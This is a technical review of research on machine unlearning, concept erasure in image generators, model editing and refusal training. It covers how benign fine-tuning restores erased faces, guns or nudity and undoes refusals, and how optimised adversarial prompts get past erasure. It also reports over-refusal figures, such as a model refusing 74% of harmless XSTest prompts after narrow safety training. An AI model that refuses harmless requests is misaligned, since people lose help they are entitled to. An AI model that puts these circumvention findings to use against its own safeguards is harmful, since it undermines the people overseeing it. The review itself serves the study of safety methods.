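### The same subject or the same sentence?

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that the wording of the retraining data matters more than its subject. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, sorts retraining text by how closely its subject matches the target, and the closest text seemed to restore the most forgotten knowledge. But the sets differed in size, so some models got more training than others, and BLUR measured recovery at a single point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* equalized the training and compared the best score from each run, most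 of the closest text's advantage disappeared. Even Latin filler text restored about as much Harry Potter trivia as descriptions of Harry Potter did.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* measures similarity of wording by counting edits:

similarity = 1 − (fewest single-character changes that turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

"Who wrote Emma?" and "Who wrote Dune?" are about different books, but both are 15 characters long and they differ in four of them, so their similarity is 1 − 4/15, or about 0.73.

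The main experiment again used ten of TOFU's authors, and the target was their full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors (average similarity to the target questions 0.23). The other asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember (0.45). In a run for which the paper gives figures, the first set restored none of the target names and the second restored up to 80%. Neither set restored any in the control, a model trained without the ten authors. Measurements in the unlearned models also fit the dot-product account: the gradient from the second set pointed much closer to the target's direction than the gradient from the first.

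The comparison is not entirely fair, because the same-subject questions usually give the author's name and ask for something else, while the test describes the author and asks for the name. Language models trained on a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other, so the same-subject data may have failed because it trained the wrong direction. A fairer set would end in the target authors' names but use different wording.

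A test without any retraining gives better evidence. The researchers gave the unlearned model the first part of the answer, up to the point where the name belongs, and it supplied the right name about 90% of the time. Gradient ascent had mostly suppressed the stock phrases that open such answers, while the names had largely survived. Questions about other authors use the same phrases, so training on them restores the phrases, and the model can again produce the names it was trained to forget.

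If that is right, unlearning with varied wording should hold up better. The researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget questions and repeated the experiment. After 50 steps of unlearning, no names returned during retraining, and supplying the start of the answer no longer produced them. The model also did better on the authors it was meant to remember, with its overlap with the correct answers rising from 0.10 to 0.41. However, the retraining still used the old wording, which now resembled the forget questions much less. The obvious follow-up is to retrain on paraphrased questions about other authors.

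Two smaller tests extend the argument to knowledge from pretraining, with mixed success. In the first, Llama 2 was trained to forget some Harry Potter trivia, then trained on similarly worded questions about other fictional worlds. Its answers about Harry Potter improved, sometimes beyond their original quality. Training on a description of the Potter characters had little effect, even though the description contained at least part of the answer to five of the ten questions. But this version of Llama 2 had not been trained as a chatbot, so practice at answering questions could have raised its scores without restoring any forgotten knowledge. In the second test, retraining on sentences from a biochemistry article, with the key terms replaced by nonsense, brought back the original facts almost completely. Those sentences still name the enzymes in the test questions, so they share both wording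 and subject with the forgotten facts.

An experiment by Deeb and Roger, cited in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, also fits the emphasis on format. A model that had unlearned exam questions on business recovered them after training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. For short questions with stock answers, shared wording seems to predict recovery better than shared subject does, and the start-of-answer test shows why. Subject may still matter, because in Hu and colleagues' book experiment the retraining data shared both wording and subject with the target, and nobody separated their effects.

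### Erased faces that return

Image generators relearn in much the same way. An early study, *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024), applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the edited models on random pictures of the same general kind. For example, a model that had lost 100 celebrities was trained on pictures of ten others. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the erased concept was recognisable before and after this training.

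| Method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 |

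The first five methods fine-tune the generator, UCE calculates its change from a formula, and MACE does both. The celebrity results are the most convincing. Pictures of ten people can't teach a model what a hundred others look like, so the faces must still have been in the weights.

After MACE had erased ten celebrities, more training made their faces recognisable in more outputs. With 50 pictures instead of the usual 250, the faces were recognisable in 16% of outputs. With 250 pictures but only 20 training steps, the figure was 12%. The amount of training was not varied for the other methods. Erasing more concepts at once made ESD's erasure easier to undo, but had no such effect on the other six methods.

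After fine-tuning, a model sometimes generated an erased concept that the prompt hadn't asked for. For example, a request for an aeroplane could produce a car when cars were the erased concept. This happened on less than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method.

Shared wording might explain part of the pattern, because the captions in the fine-tuning data had the same form as many test prompts, with a different name filled in. But the Iron Man experiment used identical wording for its captions and test prompts, and six of the seven methods stayed below 30%. So shared wording isn't enough by itself to bring an image concept back.

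Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a proof that some resurgence is inevitable if the fine-tuning gradients overlap with the erased concept. It concerns a simplified generator with a single matrix of weights, and it assumes that erasure has wiped out the part of the matrix that deals with the concept. A version with one weight w shows a problem with applying it here. The generator receives x = √α·x₀ + √(1−α)·ε, a mixture of a picture x₀ and random noise ε, and predicts the noise as wx. If erasure has set w to zero, the gradient of the average squared error is

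−2√(1−α)

which doesn't depend on the picture. Any pictures at all would push the weight away from zero, whether or not they overlap with the concept. And because w is zero, nothing of the old concept is left to uncover. The proof describes a model that learns afresh, while the celebrity experiment shows a model that kept what it had learned.

### Training on four pictures of a dog

*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic case, in which someone personalises an erased generator. In the main experiments, the harmless task was to learn a particular dog from four photographs. The methods were DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, which ties a new subject to a word by changing only a few of the weights. The table shows how often ordinary prompts produced the erased concept, in per cent. The three figures after each arrow are for DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom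 Diffusion, in that order.

| Method | Guns | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24, 6, 10 | 44 → 50, 57, 34 |
| UCE | 8 → 10, 10, 14 | 28 → 54, 53, 58 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14, 14, 10 | 2 → 30, 25, 17 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8, 4, 8 | 12 → 14, 14, 12 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6, 2, 2 | 2 → 6, 4, 2 |

Co-Erasing uses pictures as well as text to specify what to erase. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it erases. SHACE is the researchers' own method. The scores for guns change in steps of two points, as they would with 50 prompts, so small differences between methods may reflect only one or two pictures.

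Four photographs of a dog contain no information about guns, so the increases again come from what erasure left in the model. They are mostly smaller than in the celebrity experiment. That may be because a dog is less similar to a gun than one celebrity is to another, but the much shorter training and different targets could also explain it.

Testing with ordinary prompts misses some of the damage. Prompts optimised to get past the erasure made the Co-Erasing model produce nudity 12% of the time before DreamBooth fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. Sometimes adversarial prompts worked less well after fine-tuning. One kind produced guns from the ESD model 47% of the time before DreamBooth and 24% afterwards.

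In the new study, fine-tuning partly undid UCE's removal of nudity, although it had barely affected UCE in *Unstable Unlearning*. The earlier study also tested unsafe images, but UCE still produced them 65% of the time before any fine-tuning, which left little to recover. The new study again found UCE hard to undo for Van Gogh's style, where the rate went from 2% to between 2% and 6%. UCE changes how the generator responds to particular words, and Van Gogh's style has an obvious name, while nudity can appear in response to prompts that never mention it.

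Li and colleagues looked for the reason in the attention heads. They fine-tuned the original generator on several unrelated subjects and tracked each head's output in two ways. The first was the overlap between its main directions before and after training:

overlap = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

Here U₀ and U hold the r main directions of the output before and after, and the overlap is 1 if they span the same space. The second measure was the change in the size of the output. They called a head stable if neither the directions nor the size changed much. When they later fine-tuned erased generators, the stable heads ended up closer to their original outputs than other heads did. So erasure written into these heads may be easy to reverse, because later training tends to move them back toward their original outputs.

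SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads and makes the erasing changes elsewhere, using an erasure target of the same form as ESD's. With no heads frozen, the method erased guns completely, but they reappeared 34% of the time after DreamBooth training. With the stable heads frozen, they reappeared 6% of the time, and tripling the length of the DreamBooth training raised this only to 8%.

The fix seems to work much more because it restricts which weights take part in erasure than because the frozen heads are stable. Freezing 30 heads chosen at random gave 4% after DreamBooth, and so did freezing the 30 least stable. Freezing the stable heads did clearly better against adversarial prompts, with 16% after DreamBooth compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. But most of that gap existed before DreamBooth, when the figures were 10%, 34% and 28%. DreamBooth added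 6, 8 and 10 points.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that SHACE has no guarantee against training on the erased concept itself.

### Lost edits and old answers

For model editing, "undoing the change" can mean that the new answer disappears or that the old one comes back. Most measurements concern the new answer.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in several language models and then fine-tuned them, in most cases on commonsense reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. They fine-tuned by training all the weights, with LoRA, and with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, of 1,000 edits on zsRE, a question-answering dataset.

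| Model and editing method | Before tuning | LoRA | DoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Edits usually decayed, but no form of tuning consistently preserved them best. Training all the weights left GPT-J's edits almost intact but removed most of Llama 2's. MEND, which makes edits with a small trained network, also dropped from 68.3% to 49.8% on GPT-J after tuning with DoRA.

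AlphaEdit's edits tended to decay more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit writes in directions the preserved facts don't use, so nothing in the later training protects the edits. That can't be the full explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning changes a matrix only along the inputs it receives, and so doesn't disturb directions the new data doesn't use. For the edits to decay, either the new data would have to use those directions or the edited subject's key would have to move.

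Fine-tuning strengthened some edits. The success rate for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL rose from 77.9% to 81.2% after fine-tuning all the weights. One edit was supposed to make English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, but the edited model answered "United States" and gave "English" only after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that edits made together can block each other, and that fine-tuning partly undoes this. But "English" is also a very common answer to such questions, so the fine-tuned model may have defaulted to it. The edits that survived fine-tuning also tended to involve common words.

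The paper also counts how many individual edits went from success to failure, and these counts are hard to reconcile with its success rates. On GPT-J, with 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, about 21% of successful edits supposedly failed after DoRA, yet the success rate fell by less than five percentage points. The paper attributes such gaps to failed edits that began to work, but fewer than 1% of these edits had failed before DoRA, too few to make up the difference.

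When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model may return to its original answer or give a third one. One edit changed the model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". In another example, the original answer returned. Cheng and colleagues give examples but no overall rate.

Their CounterFact results allow an estimate of how far the original facts returned. In that test, an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, the new answer was more likely for 99.1% of facts. Fine-tuning lowered this to between 48.6% and 56.9%, depending on the method. If the original facts had fully returned, the figure should be close to the unedited model's, which was 20% on a smaller set of edits. A model with no preference between the two answers would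 score 50%. On average, fine-tuning therefore removed the new answers' advantage without fully restoring the old answers' lead.

Changes in activations suggest a possible cause. Fine-tuning shifted activations further than editing had, in every layer, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. Edits that later disappeared had also produced smaller shifts than edits that survived. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, like ROME, depend on matching the subject's key, so a large shift in earlier layers could prevent the match even if the edit were still in the weights.

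Cheng and colleagues report a stranger result: training only the unedited layers destroys more edits than training all layers. For Llama 2 with 1,000 edits, they report a success rate of 60.3% after training only the unedited layers and 90.6% after training all of them. But in their main results, 90.6% is the rate for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, and the rate for Llama 2 is 56.9%. If the comparison used the wrong model's numbers, the result is no longer surprising.

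### From "I don't know" back to an answer

Refusal training is only meant to suppress answers, so later training can undo it just by weakening the model's habit of refusing. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on benign data can compromise safety training. Hu and colleagues cite this finding alongside their own.

The more recent *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tested something close to refusal. It trained models to answer "I don't know" when asked for the ten authors' names, using either the ordinary loss or DPO. The names disappeared sooner than with gradient ascent or NPO, but they also came back faster, and almost completely, after a few steps of training on similarly worded questions about other authors. Fewer names returned under the same retraining in models trained with gradient ascent or NPO.

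This is what one would expect if "I don't know" only hides the answer. But the retraining data, though harmless in subject, also showed the model answering exactly the type of question it had learned to decline, which made the data very well suited to undoing the change. The experiment measures whether fictional names return, and a model's willingness to help with a dangerous request could respond differently. The experiment doesn't show how much less often a model would refuse such requests if a company tuned it on customer emails.

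### Does one explanation cover all four methods?

The overlapping-gradients explanation is best supported for the unlearning results, where researchers measured the overlap and found that it matched the recovery. It also fits the "I don't know" results. For image generators, it is plausible but untested. Fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities restored erased faces very effectively, and fine-tuning on pictures of a dog restored guns less often, but no experiment varied only the fine-tuning pictures and measured their gradients.

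Editing doesn't fit this explanation. Fine-tuning moved activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edits. To first approximation, a small step in that direction should leave an edit intact, yet the edits still decayed. This looks like damage to a delicate change, and it did not reliably favor the old answers. Unlearned models, by contrast, recovered specific names that appeared nowhere in the new data, which general damage can't explain.

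UCE and MEMIT show that whether a change survives fine-tuning depends heavily on where the method makes it. They solve nearly the same equation, but UCE kept celebrities erased through fine-tuning of all the weights, while many MEMIT edits were lost. Part of the difference comes from how success is scored. UCE succeeds if the old face does not return, whereas a MEMIT edit on zsRE must still produce one particular new answer. The rest may come from the keys. UCE's keys are the outputs of a separate text encoder, which people commonly leave frozen when they fine-tune an image generator, so an artist's name still matches the edit afterwards. MEMIT's keys come from earlier layers of the same network, which change during training.

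## Why do the methods miss some cases and damage others?

Anyone who suppresses a target has to decide which inputs the change should cover. All four methods suffer from both leakage, where the change covers too few inputs, and collateral damage, where it covers too many.

When Wang and colleagues used ESD to erase horses from Stable Diffusion, the generator still drew a horse if the prompt mentioned a jockey but no horse. A more aggressive method, STEREO, stopped this but also ruined pictures of donkeys. For model editing, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. If an edit changes his team, his country of residence may have to change too, but edited models often leave such related facts unchanged.

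The phrasing of a question can matter just as much after unlearning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used RMU to make a model forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Direct questions revealed 4% of the facts, but adding questions that didn't name the shuttle raised the figure to 80%. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse a harmless one that sounds dangerous, such as "how to kill a python process", which only means stopping a program (an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood*).

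A stronger change usually reduces leakage but causes more damage, so adjusting the strength tends to trade one error for the other. But a model can also make both errors at once because the boundary between what it forgets and what it keeps has the wrong shape. In that case, a better-shaped boundary would reduce both.

### How much damage is unavoidable?

Wang and colleagues proved a lower limit on the damage in image generators. For each prompt, they average the activations of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step. The prompts that produce horses give a cloud of such points, which they call the horse's activation region. They widen every region by a small radius and then define four quantities:

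- κ is the share of the target's region, by volume, that overlaps with the regions of other concepts.
- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ is the allowed average movement of activations on prompts for other concepts.
- L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. One is that such an L exists, both between prompts and between the original and edited models. The other is that any successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some fixed positive distance.

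Suppose the original model always draws a horse for some prompt. After erasure the probability is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε, and the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the region also belongs to other concepts, so their activations move too:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

With ε = 0.05 and, for illustration, L = 1, the estimated κ of 0.81 for horses gives a minimum of 0.81 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77. The κ of 0.27 for castles gives about 0.26. If κ is above zero, no method can erase perfectly without any movement.

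However, the limit applies to the movement of activations, which doesn't necessarily cause visible damage. L caps how much a picture can change when activations move but sets no minimum, so a donkey's activations could shift without changing how the donkey looks. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that discards finished pictures of horses, because it assumes that erasure moves activations, and the filter leaves them all unchanged.

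κ also doesn't determine γ, because κ is a share of the horse's region, while γ averages over prompts for every other concept. If donkeys filled most of the horse's region but made up 1% of the other prompts, moving them would barely change the average. The full proof includes a further regularity assumption, which has to rule out cases like this.

None of this proves anything about language models. The algebra isn't specific to images, so someone could define similar regions for facts or harmful requests, but they would have to measure κ and L again and check both assumptions. Wang and colleagues tested only object categories, not styles, people or harmful content. They couldn't get a useful estimate of κ in FLUX, a newer image generator with a different kind of attention, because it was near 1 for unrelated concepts. ESD still damaged related concepts in FLUX much more than unrelated ones.

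### Thirteen erasure methods compared

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods with dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles as the targets. They used prompts that named the target, prompts that only implied it, and prompts for neighbouring concepts. An image classifier judged the pictures. The table shows averages for six of the methods. Neighbour preservation is how well the model still draws neighbouring concepts, with the original model set at 100.

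| Method | Target drawn when named | Target drawn when implied | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 58.7% | 100 |
| UCE | 19.4% | 10.5% | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 17.4% | 24.5% | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5% | 9.0% | 71.5 |
| SLD | 0.4% | 0.5% | 58.8 |
| RECE | 0.6% | 3.0% | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 0.2% | 3.5% | 18.0 |

STEREO trains against prompts that might bring the target back, while SEOT only changes how the generator encodes the prompt. STEREO leaks little but does great damage, and SEOT does the opposite. None of the thirteen methods kept both the named target below 10% and neighbour preservation above 80.

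But the contrast between STEREO and SEOT exaggerates the trade-off, which is much weaker among the best methods. SLD and RECE leaked less than STEREO on implied prompts and preserved about three times as much. UCE leaked less than half as much as SEOT and preserved slightly more, although its results varied widely between concepts.

The link between κ and damage is strongest for STEREO. It moved neighbours' activations by 75.9 units for castles and by 233 to 257 for the four animals. Dividing each figure by κ gives a nearly constant 281 to 304, as expected if the movement is proportional to κ. Wang and colleagues infer that STEREO operates close to their limit, with an L of about 0.003. That is hard to reconcile with the result for TRUST, a fine-tuning method that moved the horses' own activations by only 15.8. If the two measurements use the same scale, erasing horses with so little movement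 requires an L of about 0.06, which would mean that STEREO moved activations far more than necessary.

The proportional law also depends heavily on castles, since the animals all have a κ between 0.77 and 0.89. When five more targets were added to fill the gap between the castle and the animals, average preservation across four methods fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. A concept's κ also changes during denoising. The castle's κ is 0.27 halfway through but 0.77 at an earlier step, so measuring at that earlier step would nearly triple the minimum of 0.26 worked out above.

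A bigger problem is that some of the chosen neighbours belong to the target category. The horse's neighbours include mares and foals, and the dog's include puppies and labradors. A generator that had forgotten dogs couldn't draw a labrador, so STEREO's preservation score of 1.8 for the dog's neighbours partly reflects successful forgetting. Mares alone give the horse a κ of 0.78. Some of the apparent link between overlap and damage may therefore come from counting members of the target category as concepts to preserve.

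### When a model reacts to a name

A single word can make an unlearned language model commit both errors. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark, took general multiple-choice questions and replaced a wrong answer with a term common in the forget set. A question about algebra might offer "Mpro", a viral enzyme, as an option. The right answer stayed the same, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point for models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. Those methods make forgotten terms improbable, which does no harm when the terms are wrong answers.

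Peleg and colleagues found an even cruder reaction in their RMU model, which failed on questions containing "Challenger" but not when the word was in lowercase. When they asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the model repeated the word "Answer". A block tied to the name will therefore miss questions about the Challenger disaster that leave the name out, and damage answers about the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean.

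BLUR also puts a forget question and a retain question into the same prompt. Hu and colleagues compare the reply with the original model's answer to the retain question alone, scoring the overlap in wording from 0 to 1. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter trivia, the overlap was 0.31 when they asked the retain question alone and 0.14 when they asked both. Adding the forget question reduced the overlap by about half or more for every method on the three datasets in their main results.

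This looks like severe damage, but the paper gives no combined-prompt score for the original model. In the one printed example, the original model explains Euler's theorem in quite different words when that question comes second in a pair, so it would have scored poorly too. A cleaner test, which inserts forget terms into otherwise unchanged questions, showed serious damage only with RMU.

Peleg and colleagues' dataset, SUITE, tests both whether a model forgets what it should and whether it keeps the rest. It lists 25 facts to forget for each of four topics. Direct questions name the topic and ask for a detail, reverse questions give the detail and ask for the topic, and indirect questions leave out the topic's name. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in answer to any of the questions.

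The retain questions range from close relatives of the target to general knowledge. Some copy the wording of a forget question but change the subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. When the researchers applied six methods using a narrower dataset, without reverse questions or these varied retain questions, every method badly damaged the model's knowledge of the facts closest to the target, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. The unlearned models got between 0% and 16% of those questions right, compared with 44% for the original model.

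### Where the overlap comes from

The boundary that training produces between what a model forgets and what it keeps may not match the one that seems natural to people. *PrivUn* (2026) tested unlearning on personal information in emails from the energy company Enron. It put only some of the private data in the forget set, as if a developer had missed the rest, and measured whether the rest disappeared too. Even when the forget set held only 5% of the data, direct questions extracted less than 1% of the forget set and less than 1% of the rest.

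The forgetting correlated most strongly with similarity of gradients (0.73), less with similarity of activations (0.36), and hardly at all with who had emailed whom (−0.04). The spread was welcome here because the developer wanted all the private data gone, but in most other settings it would count as collateral damage. The forgetting was also shallow, since fine-tuning brought much of both parts back.

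The dot product of the forget and retain gradients describes a single step. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, study what happens over many steps. They assume that the model fits every example perfectly at the start, so all gradients are zero there and only the curvature of the losses matters. For one weight at distance w from its trained value, each step of size η multiplies w by

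1 − η(1 − a)h_r + ηah_f

where h_r and h_f are the curvatures of the retain and forget losses, and a is the share of the weighting that goes to forgetting.

With η = 0.1, a = 0.3 and both curvatures equal to 1, the factor is 0.96. After 100 steps, less than 2% of any initial displacement remains, so the model returns to its old solution and forgets nothing. If the forget loss instead curves along a separate weight that the retain loss ignores, the factor for that weight is 1.03, and the displacement grows about 19-fold in 100 steps. So unlearning stalls when the forget and retain sets depend on the same directions. Raising a would let unlearning proceed, but it would also harm performance on the retain set.

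Chang and Khanna's main theorem adds the randomness that comes from training on small batches. They measure how closely the curvatures of different retain–forget pairs line up, and call this coherence, σ. The model is certain to leave its old solution if

λ ≥ √2 σ / (η[(1 − a)n_f√(n_r/B − 1) + an_r√(n_f/B − 1)])

Here λ is the largest curvature of the two sets combined, n_f and n_r are their sizes, and B is the batch size. The threshold rises in proportion to σ, so closely aligned data makes unlearning harder to start.

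Memorised examples should therefore be easier to forget, because each depends on its own quirks rather than on a pattern shared with the others. Chang and Khanna tested this on an image classifier by adding noise to the training pictures, which forces more memorisation. After 450 unlearning steps, the loss on the forget set averaged 5.6 with the most noise and 2.5 with the least, although the runs varied widely. This would fit Deeb and Roger's finding that random birthdays, which have no shared pattern, were unusually hard to recover after unlearning with gradient difference.

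However, a model can leave the old solution by collapsing rather than by forgetting selectively. The results on noisy pictures include only the loss on the forget set, so they don't rule this out. The theory explains why unlearning might fail to start, but it doesn't guarantee that the retained knowledge survives once unlearning starts.

### Ripple effects of an edit

For an edit, the boundary between what should change and what should stay depends on what the new fact implies. RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits by Cohen and colleagues, uses six tests to check this. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother. Four tests check for leakage: whether the model lists Prince as the brother's sibling, can name the professions of Prince's siblings, can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, and applies the edit when Prince's full name is used. The other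 two check for damage: whether the model still lists Prince's sister as his sister and still names the same mother.

The three editing methods tested did poorly on most of these. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. The best results came from leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used RippleEdits to measure both errors for five editing methods on GPT-J.

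| Method | Related facts that changed as they should | Facts that changed but should not have |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

On average, the edits missed over a third of the facts they should have changed and altered almost two thirds of those they should have left alone. AlphaEdit updated more of the related facts than ROME but also altered more of the facts that should have stayed the same, which looks like a trade-off. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did better than AlphaEdit on both counts.

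AlphaEdit does a lot of damage even though it is meant to protect existing knowledge, and the design of these methods suggests a reason. Their keys encode the subject, so "Prince's brother" and "Prince's mother" lead to nearly the same key. Changing the value stored under that key to edit the first fact can also alter the second, which should stay the same. A question about the new brother's siblings uses a different key, so the edit may not reach it, even though its answer should change.

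Huang and colleagues' measurements partly support this. Damage was greater when the keys of the facts to be preserved were close to the edited key or to each other. Updates to related facts worked best when their keys were moderately close to the edited one, and worse when very close keys had to produce different answers. The researchers didn't manipulate the keys, so these are only correlations.

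Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), chooses new values for the edited fact and its consequences together:

loss = Σ −log P(new answerᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum makes the new answers probable. The second limits how far each value vᵢ moves from the old output Wkᵢ, and the limit tightens as dᵢ, the key's similarity to the nearest preserved key, increases. The last sum discourages very different values for similar keys, with a weight sᵢⱼ that increases with their similarity.

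JNO improved both updating and preservation on RippleEdits by at least 7.0%. It also skips an edit when the planned values don't produce the intended answers, so some of the improvement in preservation could come from skipped edits.

### How harmless words trigger refusals

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives the example of a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet. Training a model to refuse this request also teaches it to associate offices, cabinets and documents with refusing.

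To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests to remove only the bad intent. Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed declined 3.6% of the rewritten requests. Afterwards it declined 71.4%, even though the training data included harmless requests with helpful answers. Looser rewrites, which dropped details such as the filing cabinet, lowered the rate to 45.4%. In a separate test, the harmless requests Llama 2 refused had activations closer to those of the rewritten training requests.

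*Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes this spread to overlapping gradients. The gradients for harmful requests overlap heavily with those for harmless requests that sound harmful, and ordinary refusal training hardly changed this overlap. So as the model learned to refuse more harmful requests, it also refused more of the harmless ones.

Training a model to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse safe requests too. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of requests for political manipulation. The model then refused 84.8% of such requests, up from 9.5%. Unsafe answers on three general safety tests unrelated to political persuasion fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe requests in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 2%. The training would look almost completely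 successful if judged only by the general safety tests.

### Can better retain data fix the boundary?

Peleg and colleagues' results give the best evidence that better training data can reduce both errors. They used the same methods to train Llama 3.2 to forget the Challenger disaster, with either the narrower data or SUITE, then tested both versions with SUITE's evaluation questions. In the table, figures before each arrow are for the narrower data and those after it are for SUITE.

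| Method | Facts revealed by any question | Facts revealed by direct or indirect questions | Retain questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 92% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% → 4% | 12% → 4% | 23.8% → 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% → 12% | 28% → 12% | 40.8% → 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% → 36% | 24% → 20% | 39.5% → 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% → 100% | 80% → 68% | 46.9% → 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 45.7% → 49.1% |
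| JensUn++ | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 47.1% → 50.5% |

Gradient difference, PDU and both versions of JensUn improved at both forgetting and keeping the rest, which a simple trade-off can't explain. But the "any question" column overstates SUITE's advantage, because SUITE's training data includes reverse questions and the narrower data doesn't. Gains are smaller in the middle column, which covers indirect questions that appear only in the test. SUITE also contains more data, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. The model trained with RMU still revealed every fact, so better data can't make up for a method that reacts mainly to a name.

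JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to reply that it can't verify the information. Its retain term compares the model's predictions with those of the original model. The loss is

λ_f × s × (forget term) + λ_r × (retain term), where s = |g_r| / (|g_f| + 0.00001)

Here λ_f and λ_r are fixed weights, and g_f and g_r are the gradients of the two terms with respect to the model's output scores. At the start, the model still matches the original on the retain set, so g_r is tiny and the forget term would dominate without s. If g_f is ten times as large as g_r, s is about 0.1, and the two terms then have about equal influence, apart from the fixed weights. JensUn++ also trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through the old answer.

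After unlearning all four topics in turn, the JensUn++ model revealed 3% of the facts, compared with 14% for the next best method, JensUn. JensUn also produced gibberish for 77% of questions about the forgotten topics, while JensUn++ produced none. Accuracy still fell most on the facts closest to those topics, from 44.0% in the original model to 38.7%. These tests measure how fully the refusals cover the target topics, but not whether the facts are still in the weights.

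For refusal, López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of manipulative and harmless requests on the same political subject. Adding the harmless requests to the training data cut refusals of new harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the manipulative requests paired with those new ones also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

A simple calculation can help show whether the language model got better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones or just became more willing to answer. Suppose it scores each request by how harmful it seems and refuses those above a threshold, and suppose the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal curves with the same spread. If raising the threshold were the only change, a language model that refused just 4.2% of harmless requests would refuse about 54% of manipulative ones. It actually refused 87.7% of them, so the paired data must have improved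 the boundary itself, at least for requests built in the same way on this one subject.

The same calculation gives less support to the remedy in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, which trains the model to answer the harmless rewrites. After training on 248 of these examples, the model refused 21.1% of ordinary chat requests, compared with 57.2% after training on about 22,000 general-purpose examples. Refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark also fell, from 98.6% to 92.0%. Raising the threshold alone would have lowered them to about 89%, so most of the drop in refusals of ordinary requests could come from the model being more willing to answer requests of any kind.

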